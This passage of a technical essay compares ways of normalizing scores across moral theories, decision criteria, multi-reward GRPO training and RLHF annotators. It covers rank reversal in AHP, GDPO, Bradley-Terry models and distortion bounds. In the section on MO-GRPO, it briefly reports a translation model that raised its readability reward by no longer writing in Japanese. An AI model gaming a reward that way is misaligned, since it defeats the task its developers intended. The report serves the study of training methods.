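Both theories prefer the left room, but the robot enters the right one. This violates the weak Pareto principle, which requires that an option win if every theory ranks it higher.

Szabo and Modgil consider this acceptable and compare it to Simpson's paradox. At the University of California, Berkeley, women had higher admission rates than men department by department but a lower rate overall, because they applied more often to selective departments. The comparison seems to count against the robot's choice. The departmental rates are the better guide to whether departments favoured men, and the two theories' own rankings correspond to those rates here.

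The result also depends on where each theory puts its zero. With fixed weights, adding a constant to one theory's scores doesn't change which option wins. But here, if we add 3 to both of act utilitarianism's scores, the left room wins by 4 to 3. Determining the robot's choice therefore requires comparing the theories' levels as well as their units. A simpler way to handle unreliable predictions is to include the uncertainty in each theory's estimate of the consequences, without changing the credences.

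### Later implementations

There appears to be no published account of a deployed system that uses variance voting between moral theories, or of a language model trained to do so. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues, 2025) instead describes a planner that ranks theories without giving them credences. The planner looks back from each possible outcome to check whether another action would have been less likely to violate a theory, then picks the action least likely to face such an objection. It compares actions within one theory at a time, so it needs no common unit. *MoralReason* (2025) uses 680 ambiguous scenarios to train language models to apply a specific utilitarian, deontological or virtue-based framework to new cases.

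The arithmetic of variance voting also appears in language model training. A common training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples several answers to a prompt, adds up each answer's rewards, and standardizes the totals. The reward with the largest variance then dominates. In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) instead standardize each reward separately before adding them. They prove that, with many samples and uncorrelated rewards, every reward is equally correlated with the training signal.

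They tested the method by training models to translate English into accurate, readable Japanese. Under GRPO, one model raised its readability score by no longer writing in Japanese. Another language model judged its translations better than the untrained model's in 35.6% of comparisons, compared with 68.8% for the model trained with separate standardization.

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses the same step with adjustable weights and lists implementations for three training libraries. *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) applies this method to a model that answers questions using a search engine. The rewards in *GDPO* measure qualities such as correctness, format and length, not the verdicts of moral theories. Liu and colleagues also found that a model may concentrate on an easy reward even when a harder one has a larger weight,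 so equal variance at each step of training does not guarantee equal influence on the final behaviour.

Both methods standardize rewards separately for each prompt, which makes them narrow normalizations. If the answers to a prompt hardly differ on some reward, dividing by the standard deviation magnifies those small differences, including any caused by errors in the reward model. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that, with a noisy learned reward, removing this division improved both the quality and the variety of a model's answers. A moral agent that standardized separately in every state would face the same problem, because small errors in its estimates could decide choices that hardly matter to a theory.

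## Rank reversal when several criteria are normalized

Judging options by several criteria involves the same arithmetic as adding up several people's utilities. Someone choosing a flat might score each one for rent, quiet and light, and she needs to put the scores on a common scale before adding them. But the criteria are all her own, so she can say how much quiet she would give up for a lower rent. Many methods don't use that information and instead normalize each criterion over the options listed. Adding or removing one option can then change the order of two others, which is called rank reversal.

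Researchers have studied rank reversal most in the analytic hierarchy process (AHP), which Thomas Saaty published in 1977. The user compares the options in pairs on each criterion, judging how many times as good one is as the other. The method turns these ratios into a score for each option and divides the scores on each criterion by their sum. It then multiplies each score by the weight the user has given the criterion and adds up each option's weighted scores.

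### A copy that changes the winner

*On a short-coming of Saaty's method of analytic hierarchies* (Belton and Gear, 1983) gives the best-known example of rank reversal, with three options and three criteria weighted one third each.

| | First criterion | Second criterion | Third criterion | Total | Total with a second B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 9 | 8 | 0.451 | 0.365 |
| B | 9 | 1 | 9 | 0.470 | 0.289 |
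| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.079 | 0.057 |
| Sum of scores | 11 | 11 | 18 | | |
| Sum with a second B | 20 | 12 | 27 | | |

A's total is (1/11 + 9/11 + 8/18)/3 = 0.451, so B wins. If we add an exact copy of B, A wins by a much larger margin than B did.

At first, a point on the first criterion is worth as much as a point on the second, so B's eight-point lead on the first cancels A's eight-point lead on the second. B ranks higher because of its one-point lead on the third. Adding the copy nearly doubles the sum for the first criterion but hardly changes the sum for the second. A point on the second is now worth 20/12 = 1.67 points on the first, so A's lead on the second outweighs both of B's leads.

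The stated weights are still one third each, but the new ranking is the one we would get by keeping the original sums and changing the weights to 26%, 43% and 31%. Listing A twice similarly changed the effective weights of Ann, Ben and Cal.

### Other ways to normalize a criterion

TOPSIS (the Technique for Order of Preference by Similarity to Ideal Solution) uses vector normalization, which divides the scores on each criterion by the square root of the sum of their squares. It then builds an imaginary ideal option from the best score on each criterion and an imaginary worst option from the worst scores. An option's final score is its distance from the imaginary worst option, divided by the sum of its distances from the worst and the ideal. In Belton and Gear's example, B beats A by 0.56 to 0.54, but A beats B by 0.61 to 0.48 once the copy is added.

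The next table shows the winner when we add up the normalized scores with equal weights. The last column shows the winner when we include a different option, D, which scores 11 on the first criterion and 1 on the other two. D comes third under every rule.

| Divisor for each criterion | A, B, C | With a second B | With D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | B | A | A |
| Best score | B | B | A |
| Range | B | B | A |
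| Vector length | B | A | A |
| Standard deviation | B | A | A |

The copy has no effect under the second and third rules, just as a copy had none when range normalization was applied to people's utilities. D affects both rules because it raises the best score on the first criterion from 9 to 11, which makes B's lead on that criterion count for less.

Wang and Triantaphyllou (2008) credit Belton and Gear with the ideal mode, the version of AHP that divides by the best score. Kazibudzki (2022) reports in *The AHP Phenomenon of Rank Reversal Demystified* that Saaty and Luis Vargas soon found a counterexample to Belton and Gear's repair, and that Barzilai and Golany showed in 1994 that no normalization can prevent reversal.

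### How often ranks reverse

In *Rank Reversal in AHP with consistent judgements*, Fedrizzi, Giove and Predella estimated how common rank reversal is by simulating 100,000 decisions. In the case they report, each decision had four options and five criteria, with scores drawn at random from 1 to 9. They ranked the options by the standard AHP method, removed one, and ranked the rest again. When the five criteria had equal weights, the order of the remaining options changed in about 23% of the decisions. Reversals became rarer as the weight concentrated on fewer criteria, and they cannot occur when one criterion has all the weight.

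The figure counts any change in order, so the winner must have changed less often. Random scores may also differ from real ones, which tend to be correlated across criteria. The study did not test TOPSIS or the other divisors, so it does not show which normalization reverses ranks least often. Mazurek and Calvo (2025), in *On Intensity of Preference Rank Reversal in the AHP*, trace reversals in TOPSIS to the same cause, since adding or removing an option also changes the divisors in TOPSIS.

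Reversals of this kind disappear if we multiply the scores instead of adding them. A's scores multiply to 72 and B's to 81. As with the Nash rule, changing the units does not change the order of the products, so B stays ahead of A whatever else is on the list. If the criteria have different weights, we raise each score to the power of its weight before multiplying. Fedrizzi and colleagues also tested averages between the product and the sum, and found that reversals became steadily more common as the average approached the sum.

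Multiplying, however, can give the wrong answer when the right one is known, as *Addressing with Brevity Criticisms of the Analytic Hierarchy Process* (Saaty, Vargas and Whitaker, 2009) points out. Suppose the criteria are two sources of income. One option pays $9 from the first source and $1 from the second, another pays $1 and $9, and a third pays $4 from each. The third has the largest product but pays the least in total.

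Ranks can also reverse when nobody adds or removes an option. Mazurek and Calvo found an example in a NASA manual on designing habitats for deep space. Test subjects compared 20 capabilities in pairs and recorded only which of the two was more important, and each preference was counted as a ratio of 2 to 1. Among the first six capabilities, AHP then ranks trash removal just above a room table. If we count each preference as 6 to 1, the table moves ahead, although nobody's preferences have changed. The reversal comes from Saaty's procedure for turning ratios into scores. If we take the geometric mean of each option's ratios instead, the two capabilities tie on either scale.

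### Is a reversal an error?

Saaty and his colleagues hold that adding an option can be a good reason to rank the others differently. In their example, a woman is choosing between two hats when the shop assistant finds a second one identical to her favourite. The woman then buys the hat she had liked slightly less, because she does not want to meet someone wearing the same hat. They therefore recommend dividing by the sum when uniqueness matters and using the ideal mode when it does not.

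The woman's choice is reasonable, but it does not justify dividing by the sum. The second hat gives her new information about how rare her favourite is, and she could include rarity as a criterion. In *Rank from Comparisons and from Ratings in the Analytic Hierarchy/Network Processes*, Saaty states a version of the requirement to preserve ranks that makes an exception for options that introduce new criteria and change the user's judgments. Belton and Gear's copy does not introduce new criteria or change the user's judgments, so the exception does not cover it.

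Dividing by the sum can also reverse the order of two options when a third is copied. Suppose a red hat scores 6 for style and 2 for warmth, a green hat scores 2 and 5, and a blue hat scores 5 and 3. With equal weights, blue comes first with 0.342, followed by red with 0.331 and green with 0.327. If the shop finds a second blue hat, blue still comes first, but green overtakes red by 0.248 to 0.244. The red and green hats are as rare as before, so a taste for uniqueness cannot explain the change.

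Kazibudzki instead dismisses Belton and Gear's example because AHP scores are only estimates. Users have to round their judgments to a fixed scale, and rounding can make the best option appear to tie with two others. This is a good reason to doubt B's original lead of 0.470 to 0.451, but it doesn't explain the reversal, since the scores of A and B are the same in both calculations.

Dyer's criticism in *Remarks on the Analytic Hierarchy Process* (1990) best explains the example. He calls AHP's rankings arbitrary because the method assumes that users can weight the criteria independently of the options. Someone choosing a flat cannot sensibly say whether rent matters more than quiet until she knows whether the rents differ by $10 or by $1,000. Saaty and his colleagues reply that AHP's weights measure importance and that critics mistake them for scaling constants. But the weights multiply the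 scores, so they help set the exchange rate between criteria whatever the user means by them.

### Weights tied to amounts

Equal weights do have a clear meaning if the user thinks the listed options' total score on one criterion is worth as much as their total score on another. If so, she should raise the first criterion's weight when adding a copy of B raises its total from 11 to 20. *Explaining and Rectifying AHP Reversals* (2004) recommends linking weights to normalization like this. In Belton and Gear's example, the adjusted weights are 41%, 25% and 34%, and B ranks first again.

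We can achieve the same result with fixed anchors, which are two reference scores on each criterion that do not depend on the options. The user might set rents of $500 and $2,500 as the anchors for cost, and a busy road and a silent street as the anchors for quiet. She then decides how much a drop in rent from $2,500 to $500 matters compared with a move from the busy road to the silent street. Adding new flats cannot change the scale, even if their rents lie outside the anchors.

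The drawback is that the user has to say how much extra rent she would pay to move from a busy road to a silent street, which is harder than calling two criteria equally important. Fixing the anchors does not help if she skips this step and gives the criteria equal weights without considering the anchors, because doubling the distance between the rent anchors then halves the importance of every dollar.

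Saaty and his colleagues describe a version that takes less work, in which the best score among the first options becomes the anchor and later options may exceed it. B keeps its lead if D is added after A, B and C, but A wins if D is on the first list. The user's choice can therefore depend on the order in which she discovers the options.

Deleting a criterion can change the exchange rate too. Suppose cost has half the weight and comfort has the other half, split equally between noise and smell. Flat X scores 0.3 for cost and 0.8 for noise, flat Y scores 0.7 and 0.2, and both score 0.5 for smell. Y wins by 0.525 to 0.475. If we delete smell and give its weight to noise, X wins by 0.55 to 0.45. Saaty and his colleagues object that the mistake is reassigning the weight. They are right, and the same reasoning applies to Belton and Gear's copy, which also changes how much each criterion counts.

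### Dividing by the spread of a model's answers

Training a language model with several rewards has the same structure. The rewards are the criteria, and the answers that the model samples for a prompt are the options. GRPO, the training method that standardizes each answer's total reward, calls the result the answer's advantage:

(total − mean) / standard deviation,

where the mean and standard deviation are those of the totals for that prompt. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and answers with negative ones less likely.

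Suppose the model samples two answers and scores each on two rewards worth 0 or 1. If the totals are 0 and 1, their mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are −1 and 1. If the totals are 0 and 2, the mean and standard deviation are both 1, and the advantages are again −1 and 1. An answer that earns both rewards therefore gets no more reinforcement than one that earns a single reward. (The *GDPO* paper gives the advantages as ±0.71 because it uses the sample standard deviation.) With two answers, the advantages show only which one is better, as in any narrow normalization with two options.

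Adding the rewards before normalizing them also hides which ones an answer earned. *BalCapRL* (2026), a study of image captioning, proves that GRPO cannot distinguish sets of rewards with the same total. For example, a correct answer that is too long and a wrong answer of the right length get the same advantage.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, identified a different problem, which arises even with one reward. If a share *p* of the answers are correct, and correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, dividing by the standard deviation makes the gap between them 1/√(*p*(1 − *p*)), the same formula as for Fay, who cared only about a few outcomes. The gap is 2 if half the answers are correct and 3.02 if one in eight is. Training therefore gives extra weight to questions that the model almost always gets right or almost always gets wrong.

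With large groups, this amounts to maximizing 2 arcsin √*p* instead of *p*, the model's accuracy on each question. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) attributes this result to earlier work. On this scale, raising accuracy on a question from 0 to 10% counts 3.2 times as much as raising it from 45% to 55%. Some designers might want this weighting, but those who only meant to standardize the rewards would be adopting it unintentionally.

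Liu, Chen and colleagues propose Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), which removes the divisions by the standard deviation and by the length of the answer. Dividing by length penalizes long wrong answers less than short ones. In their tests on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, wrong answers became much shorter, and answers stopped growing after the rewards had levelled off. These results provide little evidence about the standard deviation, because both divisions were removed at once and the other one directly concerns length. Their full training recipe also brought a 7-billion-parameter model to 43.3% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, but that score does not show the effect of either change alone.

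*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) defends dividing by the standard deviation, arguing that it acts as an adaptive step size, adjusting how far training moves the model on each question. *RAGEN-2* (2026) quantifies a drawback of magnifying small differences. Other things being equal, halving the standard deviation for a prompt quadruples the minimum squared error in its update. The two claims are compatible, since a larger step also magnifies errors.

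### Standardizing each reward separately

In the example with two answers, GDPO's separate standardization turns totals of 0 and 1 into advantages of −1 and 1, and totals of 0 and 2 into −2 and 2. GDPO then standardizes these summed advantages across the whole batch of prompts, which keeps the size of the updates stable and preserves the difference between the two cases.

Liu, Dong and colleagues also claim that GDPO separates answers whose totals are equal, but it doesn't do so in their example. Three answers earn 1, 1 and 0 on one reward and 0, 0 and 1 on the other. Each answer's second reward is one minus its first, so with equal weights the standardized values cancel and every answer still has an advantage of zero.

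GDPO does separate answers with equal totals in other cases. Suppose the first of four answers is correct but too long, the second and third are wrong but short enough, and the fourth is wrong and too long. The rewards are then 1, 0, 0, 0 for correctness and 0, 1, 1, 0 for length, the same numbers as Ann's and Ben's utilities. GRPO gives the first three answers the same advantage. GDPO gives the correct one an advantage of 0.73 and the two short ones 0.42 (before the batch step), because fewer answers are correct than short enough.

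Suppose the model samples two more answers like the first. Half the answers are now correct, so the gap for correctness falls to 2, while the gap for length rises to 2.12. The advantage of the correct answers falls to 0.29, which is below the 0.41 that the short, wrong answers now have. This is Belton and Gear's reversal, with sampled answers in place of copies. GRPO cannot reverse the order of two answers in this way, because it divides all the totals for a prompt by the same number.

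Standardizing each reward separately gives the most weight to rewards that nearly every answer earns or nearly every answer misses. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), which trains caregiver agents, treats this as an advantage for safety, since a rare safety violation then has a large effect on training. But a trivial formatting error has an equally large effect if it is just as rare.

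Liu, Dong and colleagues compared the methods by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools. The figures are averages over five runs.

| Training | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

Removing the division did not help here, and the model never learned the format. The correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3 and the format reward from 0 to 1, so correctness could easily dominate the total. The difference in range cannot be the whole explanation, because ordinary GRPO used the same totals and did learn the format. With a 3-billion-parameter model, GDPO led GRPO by a smaller margin, 1.7 percentage points for accuracy and 0.6 for format.

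In mathematics, they rewarded correct answers and answers of at most 4,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). On AIME problems, a 7-billion-parameter model reached 53.1% accuracy with GDPO and 50.2% with GRPO, and the share of answers over the limit fell to 0.2% and 2.1%, respectively. Before this training, the model had scored 55.4%, with 85.6% of its answers over the limit. Both methods therefore lost some accuracy in shortening the answers, although the two rewards had equal weight. On two of the other four benchmarks, GRPO was slightly more accurate.

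Lowering the weight on length to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how often the model exceeded the limit. Giving the length reward only for correct answers worked better. With this condition, GDPO reached 57.7% on AIME, above the untrained model, with 12.3% of answers over the limit. Changing the weight then had more predictable effects.

A later method, *CorrGRPO* (2026), adjusts for correlations between rewards. When combined with GDPO, it multiplies every advantage in a batch by the same number, so it changes the size of the updates but not the balance between rewards. The paper therefore claims only that the two methods are compatible, not that combining them always improves on GDPO.

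The condition on the length reward works because it reflects the judgment that a short wrong answer has no value, which can't be derived from a standard deviation. A designer could make similar judgments about other rewards. For example, she could decide how much accuracy she would give up to halve the length of the answers, and set the scale to match. This requires one person who can compare the rewards, and there is no such person when each reward represents a different annotator's preferences.

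## Reward scales that annotators' choices do not reveal

Developers train chatbots partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators pick the better of two answers to the same prompt. The developer then fits a reward model, a function that gives higher scores to the answers annotators tend to pick, and trains the chatbot to produce answers with high scores. When annotators disagree, the reward model has to combine their preferences, but their choices don't show how strong one annotator's preferences are compared with another's.

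### What a choice probability measures

The usual model of such choices takes its name from Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. If *rᵢ*(*x*) is annotator *i*'s reward for answer *x*, she prefers *x* to *y* with probability

*s*(*bᵢ*[*rᵢ*(*x*) − *rᵢ*(*y*)]), where *s*(*t*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ).

The logistic function *s* equals one half when she finds the answers equally good and approaches 1 as the gap grows. *bᵢ* measures her consistency. She picks at random when it is zero and almost always picks the answer she prefers when it is very high.

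Suppose Asha's rewards for two answers differ by 1 and her consistency is 2, while Bo's rewards differ by 2 and his consistency is 1. Both choose the better answer with probability *s*(2), or 88%. If *p* is the probability that an annotator chooses *x*, then

ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)] = *bᵢ*[*rᵢ*(*x*) − *rᵢ*(*y*)].

The left side is the log-odds of Asha's choice. Asking her more questions improves the estimate of it but doesn't separate the two factors on the right. Doubling all her rewards and halving her consistency would leave her choice probabilities unchanged for every pair of answers.

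An added assumption can separate how much annotators care from how consistently they choose. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) gives all annotators the same reward function and lets only their consistency vary. If Asha's log-odds are twice Bo's, the model must treat her as twice as consistent, because it cannot represent her caring twice as much. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, treats it as an open question when sparse and conflicting comparisons can identify an average utility.

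One person's consistency may also vary between questions. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) compares correcting an obvious spelling mistake with replacing dangerous medical advice. Nearly everyone would choose the better answer in both cases, so the Bradley-Terry model treats the two improvements as equally large.

### A pooled model still sets weights

Standard RLHF fits one reward function to all annotators' choices, regardless of who made each one. Suppose three annotators compare answers X and Y many times.

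| Annotator | Probability of choosing X | Log-odds for X |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.75 | 1.10 |
| Second | 0.75 | 1.10 |
| Third | 0.05 | −2.94 |
| Combined | mean 0.517 | total −0.75 |

X wins 51.7% of the comparisons, so the pooled model gives it a slightly higher reward than Y. If we instead fit each annotator's rewards separately and add them, Y's total is 0.75 higher than X's.

The third annotator has much less influence in the pooled model. Even if she always chose Y, X would still win half the comparisons and the two answers would tie. When we add separate rewards, her influence has no limit, because her log-odds of choosing X go to minus infinity as the probability approaches zero.

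Adding the separate rewards is correct only if the three annotators are equally consistent. If the third is more than 1.34 times as consistent as the other two, her real reward gap is less than 2.2, and X has the higher total after all. The annotators' choices would be the same in either case.

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, show that we can also think of pooling as a lottery. They assume that rewards are weighted sums of known features, and that the model gets the same mix of questions in use as in training. If the model chooses between answers with the probabilities it has learned, everyone's expected welfare is the same as if it picked a random annotator for each question and copied her choice. With perfectly consistent annotators who all label equally often, this amounts to a random dictatorship.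 Nobody can gain by misreporting her preferences, but the loss of total welfare has no upper limit, because a large majority with weak preferences can usually overrule a few people with strong ones.

### Pooled learning and the Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that a pooled model ranks more than two answers in the same order as the Borda rule. The Borda score here is the share of comparisons an answer wins against a randomly drawn alternative. The result assumes unlimited data and a reward function that can give each answer any score.

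Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. Let *P*(*x*, *y*) be the share of choices that favour *x* over *y*. The best-fitting rewards satisfy

average over *y* of *s*(*r*(*x*) − *r*(*y*)) = average over *y* of *P*(*x*, *y*)

for every answer *x*, because otherwise raising or lowering *r*(*x*) would improve the fit. The left side increases with *r*(*x*), so an answer that wins more often must have a higher reward.

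If Ann, Ben and Cal always chose the option they preferred, and chose at random when indifferent, B would win 61% of its comparisons, A and D 50% each, and C 39%. A pooled model would therefore rank B first. It would treat Cal's preference for B over A, a gap of 0.05, as equal to his preference for D over B, a gap of 0.5, because each is one step in his ranking.

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that, for consistent annotators, an answer's Borda score is its average percentile in their individual rankings. Pooled learning is thus a normalization too, one that replaces each person's utilities with percentiles. (Without ties, these have the same variance for everyone.)

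Their example is a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which aids students from low-income families. Suppose these users make up 80% of the total and each loses 1 unit of utility if the chatbot mentions the grant, while each of the others gains 20. Mentioning it raises average utility by 3.2, but a pooled model learns to leave it out.

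The Borda rule also makes the reward model sensitive to paraphrases. Suppose three of five annotators prefer X to Y, so X has the higher reward. The developer then adds a paraphrase of Y that everyone finds very slightly worse than Y. X still wins 60% of its comparisons, but Y now overtakes it with 70%, because Y beats X 40% of the time and the paraphrase every time.

Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy by Procaccia and others that weights each answer by the share of the space of possible answers that lies closest to it. *Moral Uncertainty* dealt with copied options similarly. The developer still has to decide how to measure the distance between answers.

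Real reward models cannot score every answer independently. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that a reward function restricted to a weighted sum of features can rank *y* above *x* even though every annotator prefers *x*. The same few weights have to fit all the comparisons, so the fit may get the unanimous one wrong.

### How much average utility can be lost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, define a training method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method delivers. They assume that every user's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that all users have the same consistency, *b*.

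Suppose *b* is 5. Two per cent of users value answer A at 1 and every other answer at 0, while the remaining 98% value A at 0 and every other answer at 0.00805. When A is compared with another answer, the first group chooses A 99.3% of the time and the second group chooses the other answer 51% of the time. These effects cancel, so every answer wins half its comparisons and the data do not distinguish A from the others. Yet A's average utility is 0.02, compared with 0.0079 for each of the others. If there are a great many answers, a method that has to guess from these data will almost never pick A, so it gets only about 1/2.53 of the possible utility.

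If each user makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a smaller distortion than

(*b*/2) × (1 + e⁻ᵇ)/(1 − e⁻ᵇ).

When nothing else constrains the model, the distortion of pooled learning is larger than this but at most its square.

| Consistency | Best possible guarantee | Upper bound for pooled learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The bounds get worse as users become more consistent, because their choices then reveal less about how much they care, and the choices of perfectly consistent users reveal only their rankings.

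Pooled learning can do much worse when training also has to keep the model close to the one it started from. Suppose *b* is 10, and one user in 5,000 values answer *b₁* at 1 and the other answers at 0. Everyone else values *a₁* at 0.1, *b₁* at 0 and *c₁* at 1. If annotators almost always compare *a₁* and *b₁* with *c₁* rather than with each other, *b₁* gets a higher reward than *a₁*, because *b₁* beats *c₁* in 0.025% of comparisons and *a₁* beats *c₁* in 0.022%. If the original model almost never produced *c₁*, training cannot make *c₁* common, so the trained model favours *b₁*, although the average utility of *a₁* is about 500 times as high.

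Nash learning from human feedback avoids this failure and achieves the best possible guarantee. It looks for a mix of answers that no other permitted mix beats in more than half of comparisons. (The name refers to Nash's equilibrium, not his bargaining rule.) Between X and Y, it always gives X, which wins 51.7% of comparisons. If 40% of annotators had theory R's preferences from the earlier cycle, 30% had S's and 30% had T's, it would give A 40% of the time, B 20% and C 40%. B is the least likely answer, even though its total was higher than A's when we added the scores on a fixed scale.

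The guarantee depends on all users being equally consistent. If consistency varies, users make exactly the choices they would make if they were all as consistent as the most consistent user and each person's utilities were scaled down in proportion to their actual consistency. The guarantee then applies to a weighted average in which a user half as consistent as the most consistent one counts half as much.

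### What each remedy assumes

The proposed remedies use different methods to make people's utilities comparable, so they give different results when an annotator starts choosing more consistently without caring more about the outcome.

| Method | Assumed common scale | Effect if one annotator's consistency doubles | Choice between X and Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of separately fitted rewards | equal consistency | her weight doubles | Y |
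| Same sum, each divided by its standard deviation | equal variance | none | X |
| Maximin over fitted gains | equal consistency | she tends to get less | coin toss |
| Nash learning | one vote per comparison | her votes become more one-sided | X |
| Willingness to pay | a dollar is worth the same to everyone | none | depends on the amounts |

Dividing each annotator's fitted rewards by their standard deviation removes the effects of her consistency and her unit of reward, but it also removes real differences in how much people care. It magnifies noise as well. If someone answers at random, 100 comparisons of X and Y will typically give a fitted gap of about 0.2 in one direction or the other, and the division makes this chance gap as large as a real preference. *PEBS* (2026) addresses a related problem in numerical ratings, where some raters use only part of a 0–100 scale. It estimates a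 correction for each rater but partly pools the estimates, so the correction for a rater with little data stays close to the group's.

Normalizing a reward after pooling does not correct for differences in scale between individual annotators. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that dividing a reward by its standard deviation has the same effect as changing the temperature, which controls how strongly training favours high-reward answers. The ranking of answers stays the same. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) makes a similar point about rewards that are weighted sums of features. Apart from the temperature, only the direction of the average person's vector of weights matters. The lengths of the individual vectors still matter because they help determine that direction.

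Maximin training maximizes the gain of whoever gains least. When applied to fitted rewards, it resembles the egalitarian bargaining rule and is just as sensitive to units. It therefore tends to give less to consistent annotators, whose fitted rewards are larger. Adding fitted rewards favours these annotators instead.

Wojtowicz and colleagues instead maximize total welfare while guaranteeing everyone a minimum. One possible minimum, that nobody does worse than if the model chose at random, doesn't depend on the units in which anyone's utility is measured. They tested several minimums using the choices of 2,387 annotators who had compared chatbot answers. Maximizing total welfare without a minimum left some annotators worse off than random choice would have, as did pooled learning and the random dictatorship. Higher minimums reduced average welfare, mostly because of a few annotators whose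 preferences conflicted with everyone else's.

Whitfill and Slocum collected data on the intensity of preferences by asking five labellers how much they would pay to replace one answer with another. The labellers gave more than 25,000 judgments and reported that each took roughly 6–10% longer than a plain choice. A model trained on these amounts predicted unseen amounts with 56% less squared error than a model trained on choices alone. The first model had an advantage because it was trained on the same kind of data it was tested on, but the result suggests that the amounts contain information that choices do not.

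Money could serve as a common unit, with the drawbacks of any standard good, but Whitfill and Slocum divide each labeller's amounts by their standard deviation, which removes the common unit. If one labeller would pay $10 and $2 for two improvements and another would pay $1 and 20 cents, both get the same numbers. This is reasonable for Whitfill and Slocum because they want to estimate the developer's preferences and treat labellers as measuring instruments. If labellers instead represent their own preferences, the division is variance normalization, and the size of their dollar amounts no longer affects how much each person counts.

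Asking each annotator more than one question also helps. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the population and 1 to the rest. A single comparison from each person cannot distinguish evenly divided opinion from universal indifference, so a developer can't use it to learn which answer spreads its benefits more evenly. Under some conditions, two comparisons per person reveal how preferences vary across the population, but they still reveal only the product of consistency and reward. Response times may add information about intensity, though a slow answer could also reflect slow reading.

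A developer can avoid some of these trade-offs by giving different people different answers. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends the best possible distortion guarantee to every group in a list at once, even if the groups overlap. In a test that took ratings of four coffees at face value as utilities, the worst-served group's distortion was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. The method suits coffee and chatbot answers, but not a decision that everyone has to share, such as who gets a donated kidney.

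### The angular mean

In *The End Justifies the Mean*, Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) propose a standard of fairness for shared decisions that doesn't involve comparing how strongly people hold their preferences. They study rules that rank batches of items, such as patients waiting for a kidney, by a weighted sum of the items' features. Each voter has a preferred list of weights, which we can picture as an arrow. They set every arrow's length to 1, because lengthening an arrow doesn't change the resulting ranking.

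Under their criterion, long-run individual proportionality, if a share *α* of voters has the same arrow, the collective ranking must agree with those voters' ranking on at least a share *α* of pairs, averaged over many batches.

The usual way to combine the arrows is to take their arithmetic mean. Suppose a town ranks applicants for allotments by age and by distance from the site. Sixty per cent of residents want older applicants first, 40% want younger applicants first, and nobody cares about distance. The two arrows point in opposite directions, so their mean is a short arrow in the majority's direction. The collective ranking then orders every pair of applicants as the majority would, which is the reverse of the minority's order.

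This failure is also a problem for variance normalization. If items are equally likely to lie in any direction from the centre of the feature space, the standard deviation of a voter's scores is proportional to the length of her arrow. Setting all the arrows to the same length therefore equalizes variance, and ranking items by the mean arrow is the same as ranking them by the sum of the normalized scores. Here a group with 40% of the weight has no effect on the ranking, and the voting-power argument did not cover weights this large.

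The angular mean is the arrow that minimizes the weighted sum of squared angles to the voters' arrows. If it lies *d* degrees from the arrow of the town's majority, the sum is 0.6*d*² + 0.4(180 − *d*)², which is smallest when *d* is 72. When items are equally likely to lie in any direction, two arrows *d* degrees apart give the same order for a share 1 − *d*/180 of pairs. The collective ranking therefore matches the majority's on 60% of pairs and the minority's on 40%.

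Baharav and colleagues prove that the angular mean always meets the criterion for items of this kind, which requires it to be within 180(1 − *α*) degrees of the arrow of any group with share *α*. If it were further away, we could rotate it by 360*α* degrees, directly away from that group's arrow, so that it approaches the arrow from the other side. Because the angular mean minimizes the sum of squares, small rotations have no first-order effect on the sum, and this limits how much the other groups' contributions can grow. The group's own contribution would fall by more than the others' grew, so the original arrow could not have been the minimum.

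In the town, proportionality has the strange result of ranking applicants mainly by distance, which nobody cares about. An arrow 72 degrees from the majority's puts a weight of 0.31 on age and 0.95 on distance, and it could equally well favour those who live nearby or those who live far away. A ranking by distance alone would agree with everyone on half the pairs, which meets the criterion for any group that makes up no more than half the population. Proportionality prevents a group from losing almost every time, but doesn't ensure that the rule reflects what anyone wants.

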